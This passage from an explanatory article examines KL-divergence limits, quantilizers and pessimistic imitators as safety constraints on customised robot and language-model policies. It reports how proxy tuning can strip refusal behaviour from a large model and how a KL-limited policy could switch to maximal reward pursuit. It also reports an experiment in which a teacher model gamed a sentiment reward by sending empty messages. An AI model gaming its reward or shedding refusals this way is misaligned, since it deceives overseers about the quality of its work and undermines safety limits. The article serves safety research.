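| Runner, balanced | 4,796 | 2,968 | 3,065 | 3,922 | 3,995 | 4,417 |
| Hopper, saving effort | 1,469 | 2,562 | 1,402 | 1,619 | 1,318 | 1,031 |

In seven of the nine settings, the robot did clearly worse than under the frozen policy, even with the best α. The walker's episodes ended early, and the runner moved backwards under a goal that rewarded speed. At α = 1 the product is the frozen policy again, so some value between 0.9 and 1 must do less damage, but the researchers tested none. Results were milder for policies trained on more mixed recordings, where the best α improved one setting of nine, left seven about the same and made one worse.

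The paper attributes the failures to the frozen policy's competence, because a policy that already performs near its limit can lose much more than it can gain. The confidence weighting may also have contributed, because α = 0.9 leaves a confident goal policy in control. A very weak frozen policy doesn't help either. In a simulated maze, the frozen policy never reached the goal, and neither did any combination.

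The researchers call the product a safety layer, but they measured reward rather than constraint violations. They have no formula for predicting which policies can be steered safely. They suggest some warning signs, such as when the frozen policy already scores near the maximum or when its score drops sharply after a small disturbance.

### A guarantee that needs almost no change

The paper also proves a lower limit on how the customised policy performs under the new goal:

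improvement ≥ A/(1−γ) − 2γεδ/(1−γ)².

Here A is the average advantage, or how much better the new policy's actions are than the frozen policy's, averaged over the states that the frozen policy visits. The number ε is the size of the largest such difference in any state, whether the new policy's actions are better or worse. The number δ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. This distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions, and it runs from 0 to 1.

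The second term is a penalty for reaching new states. With the usual discount γ of 0.99, rewards count over roughly 100 steps. A different action now can change the states for the next 100 steps, and what the robot does in each of those can matter for another 100. The penalty factor is therefore very large:

2 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 19,800.

The first term multiplies A by 100. Since A cannot exceed ε, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if δ is below 100/19,800, or about 0.5%. For two Gaussian policies with equal spread, the means would have to differ by less than about 1.3% of a standard deviation in every state. In the experiments, δ was close to 1, so the researchers treat the bound as a description of the trade-off rather than a prediction. With γ = 0.9, the factor of 19,800 would fall to 180, but anything more than a few dozen steps ahead would have little effect on a policy trained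 that way.

### The same idea in language models

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy (2024)* applies a related product to a large language model without changing or even reading its weights. It uses two small models, one before and one after fine-tuning. For each possible next token, the system adds the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's score. In terms of probabilities,

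p_new ∝ p_large · (p_tuned / p_untuned).

The paper's main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version as the small models. The method requires the large model's next-token scores, and the models must share a vocabulary.

Unlike the robots' weighted product, this formula contains a ratio, which has no upper limit. The formula can also transfer a loss of safety from the small model to the large one. Suppose the small model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time before fine-tuning and 45% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning has divided the odds of a refusal by 11. If the large model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, the same change in odds lowers that to 90%, so it opens with something other than a refusal ten times as often.

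The formula has the same form as the KL-penalised solution, with ln(p_tuned/p_untuned) as the reward and a penalty coefficient of 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference (2022)* interprets such solutions as updating a belief, with the original policy as the prior and exp(reward) as the evidence. A large enough reward can therefore make almost any output likely.

### How few nats a rare event needs

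The cheapest way to make an event more likely is to scale up everything that leads to it by one factor and scale down everything else by another. If the event's probability rises from p to q, the divergence is then

q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

No policy can achieve the same rise with less divergence. For p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, the two terms are 3.11 and −0.35, which sum to about 2.8 nats. The table gives the minimum for other cases.

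| Original probability | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 nats | 1.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

A developer who tests the original model on 100,000 conversations would probably never see a one-in-a-million failure, yet a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from that model is enough to make the failure happen half the time. If the failure were a thousand times rarer in the original model, the divergence needed would rise by only about 3.5 nats.

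These figures are totals for the whole episode. Over a 200-token reply, 6.2 nats averages 0.03 nats per token, which would look negligible in a training log. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence predicts forgetting well, but their tests measured a model's common behaviour. A severe accident can be so rare that it hardly affects an average.

The arithmetic shows only how far the probability of rare harm could rise within a KL budget. For it to rise, something has to reward the harm, or reward behaviour that brings it about.

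### When the original policy is an imitation

So far we have treated the original policy as trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* points out that developers often trust the people whose behaviour a model imitates, and that the model only approximates those people. Limiting how far a customised policy diverges from the model may therefore not limit how far it diverges from the people.

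The reason is the direction of the divergence. Training a predictor makes KL(people‖imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. Training does much less to stop the imitator from giving probability to things people never do. If the imitator gives a probability of 1% to an action people never take, but otherwise matches them, KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A customised policy that copies this imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

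A careful predictor has good reason to leave such gaps. It has little evidence about what people would do in a new situation, so it should give some probability to many possibilities. Reinforcement learning can then search these for the ones that earn the most reward.

The paper makes this precise for an idealised imitator called Solomonoff induction. This imitator gives every computer program that could predict the data a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then adjusts the weights by how well each program predicted what people did.

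The proof constructs a twin for every program. The twin makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, so no amount of past data can separate the two. From then on, it predicts that the person will pursue the reward as effectively as possible. The twin needs extra code to describe the event and the reward, carry out a search, and specify a number related to how much reward to aim for. If this adds Δ bits, the twins together keep at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy can therefore switch to pursuing the reward while adding only about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats) of divergence at the switch and almost none afterwards.

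This bound does not depend on how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and the paper proves this happens extremely slowly. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem is more alarming if Δ is small. If the extra code were 1,000 bits long, the switch would use 693 nats, far more than a total limit of 10 or 20. But a limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens, which would be enough. The theorem proves only that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward exists within the limit. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward, and whether training would find it depends on the agent's abilities. The researchers argue from earlier work that, for a capable agent with an imperfect reward, nearly maximal reward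 would often be dangerous. The proof does not apply directly to real language models, because they are not Solomonoff inductors.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would be worse. The paper shows that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward gain probability, even if the imitator copies people perfectly. For example, a limit of 10% lets the policy move ten percentage points of probability onto an action the original policy never took.

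### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for the effect in practice, the researchers trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Both the imitator and the student were Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text but not to act as a chatbot. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a small sentiment model scored from 0 to 1. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

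The researchers used a network design, rather than a penalty, to keep the total divergence from Mixtral over each episode within a fixed budget. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, but left out one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so sending more added very little divergence. Teachers with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

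In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 84.7%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but compared with shorter conversations, the share of empty messages was as high with 10 nats and higher with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

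They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they did not measure this. If they are right, a teacher who always did so would be more than 10 nats from real conversations, since ln 22,000 is about 10. The experiment shows that a simple behaviour can have a small KL divergence from an imitator even when it seems unlike anything people do. It doesn't show that the best-rewarded behaviour is generally simple, which the full theoretical argument also depends on. A silent teacher is unhelpful but not dangerous, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models.

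### Limiting every action instead of the average

KL divergence averages over actions, so it can stay small even when one rare action becomes much more likely. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits how much more likely any action can become. It ranks the original policy's actions by reward and samples from the top share q (the best-scoring tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to their original probabilities.

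No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (original expected harm) / q.

*MIRI's New paper (2015)*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, puts the limit at 10 times the original cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. It adds that no other strategy with the same cost limit does better.

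The three-action robot arm from the introduction shows the difference. Action C, the fastest, swings through the place where the operator stands.

| | Original | KL penalty, b = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 90.0% | 44.2% | 0% |
| B (faster) | 9.9% | 35.9% | 99.0% |
| C (unsafe) | 0.1% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Average add-on reward | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| KL from original | 0 | 1.20 nats | 2.30 nats |

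The quantilizer moves further from the original policy, earns slightly more reward and takes the unsafe action a twentieth as often. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), here 2.30 nats. An arbitrary policy with that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to 43%, but the quantilizer can raise it to at most 1%. Lowering q to 0.001 would remove the protection, because the arm would then always take action C.

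Best-of-N has a similar limit, since choosing among N proposals makes any action at most N times as likely as under the original policy. For rare harms, this bound is more informative than knowing that the KL divergence from that policy is at most ln N nats.

The guarantee assumes that the reward can overrate an action by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) examined what happens when this assumption fails. If the hidden part of an action's value could be unboundedly good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If it could be unboundedly good but only slightly bad, either pure optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

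Carey also notes that in a continuous action space, a method that always picks a single action cannot have this guarantee. The original policy gives any exact action a probability of zero, so always choosing one increases its probability by an unlimited factor. This applies to the product of Gaussian policies as the researchers ran it, because their robots always executed the central action.

In Carey's experiments, the systems learned from recordings of people playing three games, but their reward differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, for example, the agent was rewarded for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finishing line. Quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring recordings, did better by the designer's standard than pure optimisation in all three games. They did not consistently beat plain imitation. With q =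 0.01, they did much better in a hopping task but somewhat worse in Mountain Car and a pinball game. Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee held. The networks imitated the recordings only approximately, and their errors may have outweighed the benefit of choosing better recordings.

### Applying the limit at every step

As with capped corrections, a limit on each decision weakens over a sequence of decisions. Suppose an accident requires three unusual movements in a row, and each has a 1% probability under the original policy. The accident then happens one time in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each movement ten times as likely, it happens one time in a thousand. Over n decisions, a particular sequence can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely, or 100,000 times for five decisions. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated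 games.

The compounding is less severe when each decision carries its own separate risk. If one action in a thousand is unsafe and the situations stay the same, 100 decisions contain 0.1 unsafe actions on average, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to at most 1, which is still a factor of ten. But a robot's actions change the situations it meets, so the total harm can exceed ten times the original even when the limit on each action holds.

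A designer could keep the factor at ten for a whole episode by making the limit on each decision stricter. With 100 decisions, no action's probability could then rise by more than 2.3%, which leaves almost no room to customise the policy. Ranking whole episodes and choosing from the top tenth avoids this, but the system has to predict complete episodes before it acts. The designer could instead limit how much more often the policy visits each state. If it visits no state more than ten times as often as before, harm that depends only on the states visited can grow at most tenfold. This requires a good estimate of how often the original policy visits dangerous states, which usually have the least data.

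### Allowing only what every plausible imitator allows

A quantilizer that samples from an imitator inherits the imitator's mistakes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of models that all fit the demonstrations reasonably well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

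Suppose two plausible models of an operator assign different probabilities to the slow, faster and unsafe movements. The first assigns 80%, 19% and 1%, and the second assigns 60%, 40% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each movement, which gives 60%, 19% and 0%, and asks for help in the remaining 21% of cases. It rules out the unsafe movement because, under one plausible model, the operator would never make it.

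If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the pessimistic probabilities are never higher than the true ones, so any policy within a given KL divergence limit of the pessimistic imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. With a suitable inclusion threshold, the true model stays in the set with high probability, provided that it was among the initial candidates. The sum of the cubes of the system's probabilities of asking for help is also finite, so the probability of asking tends to zero over time.

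Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and the researchers had no practical version to test. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might share the same mistake.

Even an exact pessimistic imitator would rule out a forbidden action only if the demonstrators never take it. If they take it once in a thousand times, a policy 2.8 nats away can still take it half the time.
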